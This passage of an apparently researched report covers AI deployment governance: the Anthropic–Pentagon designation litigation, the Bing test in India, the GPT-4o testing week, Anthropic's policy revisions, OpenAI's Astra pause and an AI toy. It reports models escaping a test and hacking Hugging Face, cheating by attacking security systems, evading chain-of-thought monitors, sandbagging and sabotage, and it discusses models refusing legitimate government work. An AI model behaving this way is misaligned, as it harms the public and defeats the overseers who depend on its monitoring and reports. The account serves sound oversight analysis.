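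The talks did not quite end with the designations. The next day, 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What Anthropic could see and change

Michael had set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation if it thought someone had crossed its "redlines". Soldiers who rely on software are in danger if its supplier can switch it off remotely, whatever the supplier's motives.

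According to Lin, though, Anthropic had no such switch. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that its role ends when it hands a model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. After that, it cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The model also does not change by itself. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud hosts test on prompts resembling real tasks before the Pentagon approves it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

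The two limits on military use were only contractual promises. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If an agency had used Claude to monitor Americans on a large scale, Anthropic might well have learned of it from the press.

The government's argument changed as these facts came out. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he filed a second declaration that dropped the claim and dealt only with the risk of updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They said the department worried that Anthropic might hide restrictions in a future version and that testing would miss them. Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*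 quotes Anthropic's reply, which called this "a supply-chain risk designation in search of a justification".

The remaining worry has some basis, because language models do sometimes refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the result. But a unit under fire can't wait for a fix the way a public health office usually can, and no set of test prompts covers everything that may come up in a war.

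But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this way than any other "black box" AI model. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new version, so it could keep a working version until it is satisfied with the next. These risks are good reasons to test thoroughly and have a second supplier ready, but they justify treating Anthropic differently only if its stated limits make it more likely than other companies to train unwelcome refusals into a model. Lin saw no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would do so secretly. The appeal judges were more willing to believe that it might build in restrictions the Pentagon didn't want.

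### Who decides a borderline case

The phrase "mass surveillance of Americans" is vague. If an analyst asks Claude to search a large set of foreign messages, some of which Americans sent or received, someone has to decide, perhaps quickly, whether that counts as mass surveillance.

According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. In his memo, he called this a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin took it as an offer to permit exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the usage policy. These readings are closer than they seem. Allowing exceptions makes the limit more flexible than a flat ban, but if only a company executive can grant them, the limit is still a veto to an officer with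 ten minutes to act, at least when no executive can be reached in that time.

A second dispute concerned Claude's use in a real operation. An Anthropic executive commented on the use to a company that supplies operational software to the Pentagon, and Michael later described the comment as questioning whether the use was proper. RedState reports that press articles Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The administrative record does not establish whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Anthropic took no steps to stop the use, and Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon before the February orders that the company had no objection to it.

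Even so, Michael treated the comment in his memo as the last in a series of events that had raised Anthropic's risk level. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it is not surprising that someone at Anthropic asked a company that might know. If each side had named a contact and agreed on how to ask such questions, the comment might not have looked like a threat.

The two sides tried several ways to settle the dispute. They negotiated by email for three months and met in person. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one. Both sides also argued their case in public, which made the talks harder. Michael's memo cites the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrust. The designation letter gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal to the same department that had designated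 it, and Anthropic did not see the reasoning behind the decision until after it had sued.

No neutral party assessed the risk. Pentagon regulations require the under secretary responsible for intelligence to write a risk assessment before a section 3252 designation. Michael wrote it instead, while he was also the Pentagon's negotiator. He said a reorganisation had given his office the job. Any escalation channel inside the Pentagon ended with Hegseth, who could have stopped the deployment but was also demanding that Anthropic give way.

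### Inability or refusal

The Pentagon said publicly in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, it could have kept to the limits with little difficulty. It needed no new technology, staff or money, and it had been using Claude Gov under both limits since March 2025. This was a refusal by the rough test of whether a team would comply if someone else supplied the resources. Hegseth's remark about vetoes also suggests a refusal, since no help from Anthropic could have resolved his objection.

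Some parts of the case look more like inability than refusal. Michael may have had no authority to accept the limits, because Hegseth's January memo required the "any lawful use" wording in every AI contract. But Hegseth had written that rule and could have made an exception. A commander might also be unable to promise that no analysis will ever cross a vaguely defined limit. Clearer definitions could have helped, and the exchange of drafts suggests that both sides thought wording might solve at least part of the problem.

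The Pentagon's refusal can be defended on principle even if it doesn't plan to do what the limits forbid. The America First Policy Institute, which is allied with the Trump administration, makes this case and was the only group to file a brief on the government's side in the D.C. appeal. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, it argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. On this view, a supplier that can withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. But an organisation may change its plans, which is presumably why Anthropic wanted the limits in writing. The Pentagon had offered to be bound by the law, but Anthropic's complaint about surveillance was that the law had gaps.

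### Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. It objected to the use of a security law as punishment. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) stressed that it did not contest the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers.

Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, add harmful functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that Congress had covert acts in mind, such as hidden malicious code, so a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms, however stubbornly.

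She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The law allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and it requires the secretary to tell Congress which ones he considered. In his letters to Congress, Hegseth asserted that no such measures were available but did not discuss any. The Pentagon could instead have ended its contract, with Anthropic's help.

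Lin then concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's "radical left" politics and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in the posts that announced the measures. The Pentagon had accepted the usage limits for two years, and first raised the idea of a designation only after newspapers had reported the dispute. Afterwards, the government kept discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which would be strange if officials feared sabotage. Lin added that the company had a right to see the government's reasons and answer them before the designation took effect. Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that it had remote access to Claude.

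Her ruling does not force the Pentagon to use Claude or accept the limits, and the department can still end the relationship by ordinary means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

Anthropic challenged the other designation directly in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In April three judges declined to suspend it while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

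Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a majority of himself and Judge Neomi Rao, based their argument on the word "manipulate". FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile acts, because the neighbouring words include "sabotage" and "maliciously". The majority disagreed because "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent.

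The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed under the contract. That fear doesn't depend on remote access, so the facts that had defeated Michael's original theory mattered much less in this court.

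The majority also accepted that no milder measure would be enough and that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow and uncertain review of every system that used Claude. The judges doubted that the label had hurt Anthropic more than an ordinary termination on the same grounds would have, and noted that the company's reported value had since passed $900 billion. They held that giving Anthropic a chance to object afterwards was enough because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly.

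Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", Law&Crime reported. In her dissent, she argued that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it, so "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike, even a lawful one applied in good faith.

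| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract dispute |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes | No |
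| Outcome | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The two rulings are compatible on what the statutes mean, and the D.C. judges wrote that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But the courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. The D.C. majority pointed out that the department had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from those negotiations, that officials were willing to make a deal in private while making an example of the company in public. Her reading better explains Michael's email of 4 March, while the majority's better explains why the threat came only after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms for months.

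Training a model to refuse enforces a developer's safety requirements more dependably than a contract term, because it doesn't rely on the customer's honesty. But under the majority's reading in the D.C. ruling, it is also the clearest case of manipulation. RedState reports that Katsas called Anthropic's interference with Claude's functions a "certainty" and not merely a risk. The National Law Review suggests the same reasoning could apply to a software company that cuts off customers who don't pay, or one that sends out updates. It could also apply to every major AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse something, though the government would still have to find that the risk justified exclusion.

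Contractors now have their own compliance problem. The ban covers the use of Anthropic's products "as part of the performance of" a Pentagon contract, and it isn't clear whether this includes an accounting tool that uses Claude. A company may not know which model its accounting software runs on. Some contractors may remove everything connected with Anthropic because they can't tell what the ban requires.

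### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's argument that the panel had "transformed a statute aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor. In the petition, Anthropic also objects that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when the statute itself describes the threats Congress had in mind.

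The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. In the meantime the FASCSA designation stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but other agencies may use it. The government's appeal against Lin's March order had been on hold at another appeals court until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

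### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the orders against Anthropic. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had rejected, but also published its own limits. Its models were not to direct autonomous weapons, carry out mass domestic surveillance or make high-stakes automated decisions about people.

OpenAI relied on several protections. The contract tied the Pentagon's use of the models to existing laws and policies on surveillance and on human control of weapons. OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, which makes it harder to build them into a drone or a missile, and would keep control of the safety software around them. Some OpenAI employees with security clearances would stay involved in the work. After a few days of criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording against the intentional surveillance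 of Americans.

OpenAI's software and staff were close enough to the work to have some chance of noticing if the Pentagon broke its promise. Anthropic had a stricter promise but no way to check whether the Pentagon kept it. It is hard to judge from outside how good OpenAI's chance is, because the company published only extracts from the contract and its cleared employees cannot discuss what they see.

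In a memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater" and much of the two parties' messaging "just straight up lies". The news site The Information published the memo, and Lin described it in her ruling. Amodei was not a neutral source, since he was criticizing a rival that had just won business his own company was losing.

Other critics made more specific objections, mostly about the wording. A ban on intentional surveillance may leave room for collecting Americans' data incidentally. US agencies can also lawfully buy some personal data from commercial brokers, and AI makes it far easier to combine that data into a detailed picture of someone's life. The limit on autonomous weapons applied where law or Pentagon policy already required human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the rules as they stood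 when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. This answer addresses future changes but not gaps in the existing rules, which were Anthropic's main worry about surveillance.

The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms, so its quarrel with Anthropic seems to have been mainly about a supplier setting limits stricter than the law, or perhaps about Anthropic itself. Safety software that can block a request could fail a soldier at a bad moment at least as easily as a contract clause that nobody can enforce. If the Pentagon had mainly feared technical interference, OpenAI's arrangement should have troubled it more than Anthropic's.

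### A licence for "any lawful Government purpose"

The civilian side of government soon made the same demand. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can use, proposed a standard clause for AI purchases. The clause would require suppliers to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems for any lawful government purpose, and would bar their models from refusing to produce an output or analysis because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. After industry objections, the agency left the clause, still a non-binding draft, out of its spring contract update and took comments into April.

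A clause like this would settle in advance the question Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over. An agency would no longer have to ask a developer for an exception, as the disease-control agency in effect did in 2025, because a refusal based on company policy would breach the contract. Developers could still decline to sell to the government. Those that did sell would probably need a separate government version of their models, since signing a licence does not remove refusals trained into a model.

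The clause would be hardest on integrators. Many agencies buy AI as part of another company's product, and an integrator cannot grant rights it doesn't have. If the developer's usage policy forbids a use that the law allows, a small software firm would have promised the government something only the developer can deliver. It would have to persuade the developer to change its terms, find another model or give up the contract.

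## Release conditions that launch teams could not meet in time

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over a model that the armed forces were already using. Other safety requirements apply before a model reaches the public. For example, a review board may have to approve the model, or testers may have to finish a set of checks. The developer's own launch staff or a close partner usually has to meet these requirements, and when they can't, the reason is most often a lack of time.

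### The Bing test in India

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and builds products on its models. The companies created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. In a statement of its safety policies, Microsoft says that the board's procedures date from 2021 and that models above certain capability thresholds need a review before their "first release or downstream deployment".

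In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, described the test to The New York Times in June 2024. Some OpenAI employees believed that the new Bing contained GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model and still unreleased. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft never got the safety board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

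Microsoft at first denied that it had tested an early version of Bing in India without the safety board's approval. Its spokesman Frank Shaw said that the tests had used no OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the board had approved GPT-4 before Microsoft first released it in early 2023. The company reversed its denial later the same month and confirmed that it had run the tests without approval. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, a blog post from that month, quotes the Times reporter Kevin Roose, who called such a public reversal very rare and said that clearly not everyone at Microsoft had known about the bypass, or wanted to admit it.

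Farrow and Marantz gave more details in April 2026 in a New Yorker article about OpenAI's chief executive, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* According to a summary in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), OpenAI had advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead anyway. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting where Altman had not mentioned it. Windows Central, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, likewise says that an independent director learned of the test from an employee after a meeting Altman had attended. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New Yorker that the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

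The test produced warnings. Fortune (2023) found that users in India had received disturbing replies from the chatbot months before February 2023, when it told Roose that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Semafor reported that a Microsoft executive first said the company had received no negative feedback from India, then conceded that its analysis had missed some cases. Uber's self-driving unit also failed to act on an internal warning before its fatal crash in 2018.

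According to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which relays another Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI again warned Microsoft before the public launch about the risks of putting a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing. Microsoft launched it anyway. Microsoft was the deployer but also OpenAI's largest backer, which must have made it harder for OpenAI, the developer, to insist.

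Microsoft seems to have skipped a review that it could have carried out. By the company's own account, the procedure had existed for at least a year, and reviewers did approve GPT-4 before the 2023 launch. None of these reports mentions a shortage of reviewers or an unanswered request for an exception. The Bing team may have thought that a limited test didn't count as a release, although the phrase "first release or downstream deployment" seems to cover a test on members of the public. Or the team may not have known about the rule. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India since late 2020, so staff may have treated the new model as another update to an old experiment.

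On paper, the joint board could have stopped the test, but no one asked for its approval. OpenAI's advice against the test was evidently not binding, and its directors could not object because they did not know about the test. Neither company is known to have recorded a waiver. The public learned of the missing approval from a former employee about a year and a half later, and Microsoft's first response was wrong.

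### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI carried out the required tests before launching GPT-4o in May 2024, but had very little time for them. It had published its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for measuring whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, in December 2023. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) reported that an advisory group would review safety reports and send them to executives and the board. The executives would decide, and the board could reverse their decision.

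GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply the framework. OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date, and testers compressed their evaluations into a single week, according to a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal reprinted in July 2024. Three people familiar with the events said that members of the safety team had felt pressed to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

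A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, gave the Post a more favourable account. The team realised in April that time would be short and told company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team rehearsed the evaluations and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the advisory group to expect limited time to study the results.

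This employee said a week was enough for the tests, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and was "just not the best way to do it". Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokeswoman, said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She cited extensive internal and external tests, and multimedia features that OpenAI had held back for further safety work. The company promised to allow more time in future.

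The team sensibly reported the problem early to people with the power to act, and having a tested fallback made it much easier for them to reject the new version. But if a week of testing was too short to reveal a subtle danger, nobody would have known that the fallback was needed. Employees told the Post that they had expected the model to pass, and none of the three said that it had failed a test. They complained that OpenAI had treated its new procedure as an afterthought.

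The OpenAI leaders who chose the launch date could have given the testers a second week. They faced no outside deadline, such as one set by a court or regulator, and money doesn't seem to have been the constraint, since OpenAI spent freely on evaluators. A month after the launch, Hilton, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the framework "well-drafted and thorough" but warned more generally that teams may have little recourse when the company gives them too little time to follow it. An employee who thought the company had broken one of its commitments could complain only to the company.

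OpenAI's executives could have delayed GPT-4o, and its board could have overruled them. Because the company considered the requirement met, it had no exception to record, and the public learned about the compressed week of testing from the press. Later in 2024, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's safety committee to oversee security practices as an independent body*, OpenAI gave a committee it had formed in May independent oversight of safety in model development and deployment. This partly separated the people who choose launch dates from the people who judge whether a model is ready.

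### Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

A developer that can't meet its own release condition can also rewrite the condition. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. If Anthropic could not provide those safeguards in time, it was supposed to pause.

Anthropic's policy had a tier of protection called ASL-3, which included a standard for preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed this standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, roughly employees who have or can get access to the systems that handle the weights. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, its first model released under ASL-3. Anthropic said it applied the tier as a precaution because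 it could not rule out that the model needed it.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. The dates support the suspicion but don't prove it. A company preparing to apply a standard for the first time may well find that part of it is badly drafted. But stopping a determined employee with legitimate access is hard and slow, and a company that still had to do this a week before a launch would have had an obvious reason to drop the requirement. Anthropic did publish the change in the policy's list of revisions, so outsiders could find it. The amendment removed the stricter rule for every later model at that tier, which a waiver for Opus 4 alone would not have done.

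Anthropic went much further with version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and drops the general promise to pause whenever safeguards fall behind. Anthropic instead promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic argued that no single developer could meet some of the higher requirements. Its main example was security against the most capable state hackers. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that this was impossible at present and would likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also cited the difficulty of proving that a model is or isn't dangerous, and the lack of government action. It said it could have defined the higher tiers loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated their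 purpose. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would help nobody if it stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead.

RAND's judgement makes the first argument strong, because if the required security does not exist, no company can meet the requirement. But the old policy called for a pause in that situation, and a company can pause without anyone's help. Kaplan objected that pausing alone would do no good. He may be right, but a company that refuses to pause for that reason is still able to comply. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw the new version of the policy as a sign that methods for assessing risk were falling behind the models. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever triggering a warning.

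Under the earlier policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer decided whether a model had met the conditions for release, and the board approved changes to the policy. In a 2024 exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amanda Askell of Anthropic mentioned an anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of the policy. Staff can use such a hotline to expose a team that breaks a rule, but it is less useful when the company's leaders have lawfully changed the rule.

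### OpenAI's pause of Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI kept a requirement in place and stopped the work that did not meet it. A few weeks earlier, two of its models had escaped from a test of their hacking skills, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra, a newer model, was not involved, but on the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded from early test results and expert assessments that Astra might be even more dangerous.

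The Preparedness Framework calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than "High", the level below. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not "rule out" the Critical level for Astra.

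The unmet condition concerned security inside OpenAI. The framework requires safeguards for a model this capable even before release, because it could do harm during training or testing. OpenAI now required isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and tools, stronger protection of the model's weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. Many research teams were running Astra on systems that didn't meet these standards, so OpenAI paused their work until the systems met them.

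OpenAI held back several kinds of work for different lengths of time, though news coverage often described a single pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) give most of the details.

| What OpenAI held back | Why | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use the internet | The Hugging Face break-in | One by one, after checks |
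| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models meant for release | To secure research systems and extend monitoring | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | To gather more evidence of safe behaviour and set stricter security standards | 28 August |
| Astra work on systems below the new standard | Possible Critical hacking ability | As each system met the standard |
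| Some smaller experimental training runs | OpenAI gave no separate reason | Still on hold on 1 September |

Meeting the new standard took substantial engineering work. On 18 August a "significant number" of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first. The company described "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The research teams could not meet the requirement at once, but they could meet it within weeks, given money and engineers.

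OpenAI's August announcements do not name the person or committee that ordered the pause, but they are more specific about emergencies. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

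This rule sets out in advance what happens when people are unsure whether it is safe to continue. The GPT-4o procedure apparently left that to judgement under pressure. Under the rule, a researcher with a deadline has to show that continuing is safe, even if the safety team hasn't proved that it is dangerous. OpenAI did not say what happens if the three teams disagree.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. By then OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards for outside users. It had trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, and the model refused 91.5% of harmful requests in a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced hacking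 functions to a small group of testers.

OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after the incident and already knew which behaviour to look for. On 9 September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that a lack of failures in such tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

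OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the pause. The system card says that internal work that did not comply with the safeguards stopped until it complied, and the card mentions no waivers. It also says that new versions of Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether the model behaves as intended, before employees could use them widely.

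OpenAI disclosed some remaining risk in its *Safety overview* (2026), released on the same day as Astra. The monitors rely partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. The overview reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI said that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than its predecessor overall. Still, the monitors, one of the safeguards on which the release depended, were somewhat weaker with the new model.

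Part of the burden also moved to OpenAI's customers. The company extended its monitoring to external use of Astra with tools, and warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review a paused action and continue. If a company's software uses the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops, and the company has to design its product to handle the interruption.

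Critics thought OpenAI had moved too late. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade Research, said it should have paused Astra straight after the Hugging Face incident, according to Techlusive's *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI later said that its two-week halt after the incident covered some of Astra's training, which partly answers this criticism. A more lasting problem is that OpenAI wrote the new security standard during the pause and then judged for itself when its teams had met it. It promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model's abilities, but those tests would not let outsiders decide whether work could resume.

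The pause had a commercial cost. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. No government order seems to have forced the pause. The White House said that OpenAI had informed it voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards over cyber risks*, Fiegerman (2026) reported for Bloomberg that Altman played down the delay, writing that OpenAI needed "a little longer" and still meant to make the model generally available.

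Three weeks after the release, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

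## Small product makers: an AI toy and open-weight licences

OpenAI could secure its systems for Astra within weeks because it had the money and the engineers. Most companies that build products on a large developer's model are much smaller, and they are bound by terms the developer wrote for all its customers. FoloToy, a toymaker based in Singapore, sells a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma, which in 2025 ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the toy broke OpenAI's rules, OpenAI could cut off FoloToy's access to the model. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot do this, and may never learn that a toymaker is using it.

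### What OpenAI asked of toymakers

In 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group, asked OpenAI about companies that use its models in children's products. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, PIRG's annual toy safety report (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), quotes the terms, which required companies to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to age-inappropriate content, such as graphic self-harm, sexual or violent material. OpenAI also said that it offered customers some tools for detecting harmful content and monitored its services for violations. PIRG could not tell whether toymakers had to use the tools, or whether any did.

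These terms specify a result but leave the method to the toymaker. The result was hard to guarantee with this model. OpenAI did not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT and had released no chatbot for them. FoloToy therefore had to make the model safe for small children even though OpenAI did not offer it to them.

### What PIRG found in November 2025

PIRG bought four AI toys but could fully test only three, because the fourth never stayed connected to the internet for long enough. Adult researchers asked each toy about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in brief exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

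In brief exchanges, Kumma usually gave a little information and then changed the subject. When asked about cocaine, it said the drug was very harmful and suggested talking about something fun. On its default setting, it also listed likely places to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising the child to ask an adult. Its step-by-step instructions for lighting a match came from another company's model, Mistral Large. Owners could select that model on a web page, so FoloToy had more than one model to make safe.

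The worst results came in long conversations with GPT-4o. After a researcher mentioned "kink", the bear listed sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other sessions it raised sexual role-play scenarios that the researchers had not mentioned. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer, so a toymaker following the company's announcements could have known to test long conversations.

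The other two toys did better. Miko 3, a small robot, remembered almost nothing from one prompt to the next, which made it hard to steer into inappropriate answers. Grok, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio (unrelated to the Grok chatbot), kept to its limits even in long sessions. Curio's privacy terms list OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so its toy probably used a similar model. If so, at least one toymaker could meet the requirement.

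PIRG's tests cannot show how often a child would hear such things. The researchers were persistent adults, and the toys answered the same question differently on different occasions. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child is unlikely to ask these questions the way the researchers did.

### The suspension and the return to sale

PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. The next day, PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and promised a safety audit of every product. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension, as *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* notes.

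OpenAI told Fox Business, in *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, that its rules apply to every company using its API and that it monitors and enforces them. But in this case OpenAI enforced them only after a consumer group had bought the bear and talked to it for an hour. Either OpenAI's monitoring had missed such conversations or nobody had acted on what it found. There is no public sign that FoloToy had told OpenAI it was struggling to keep the bear within the rules.

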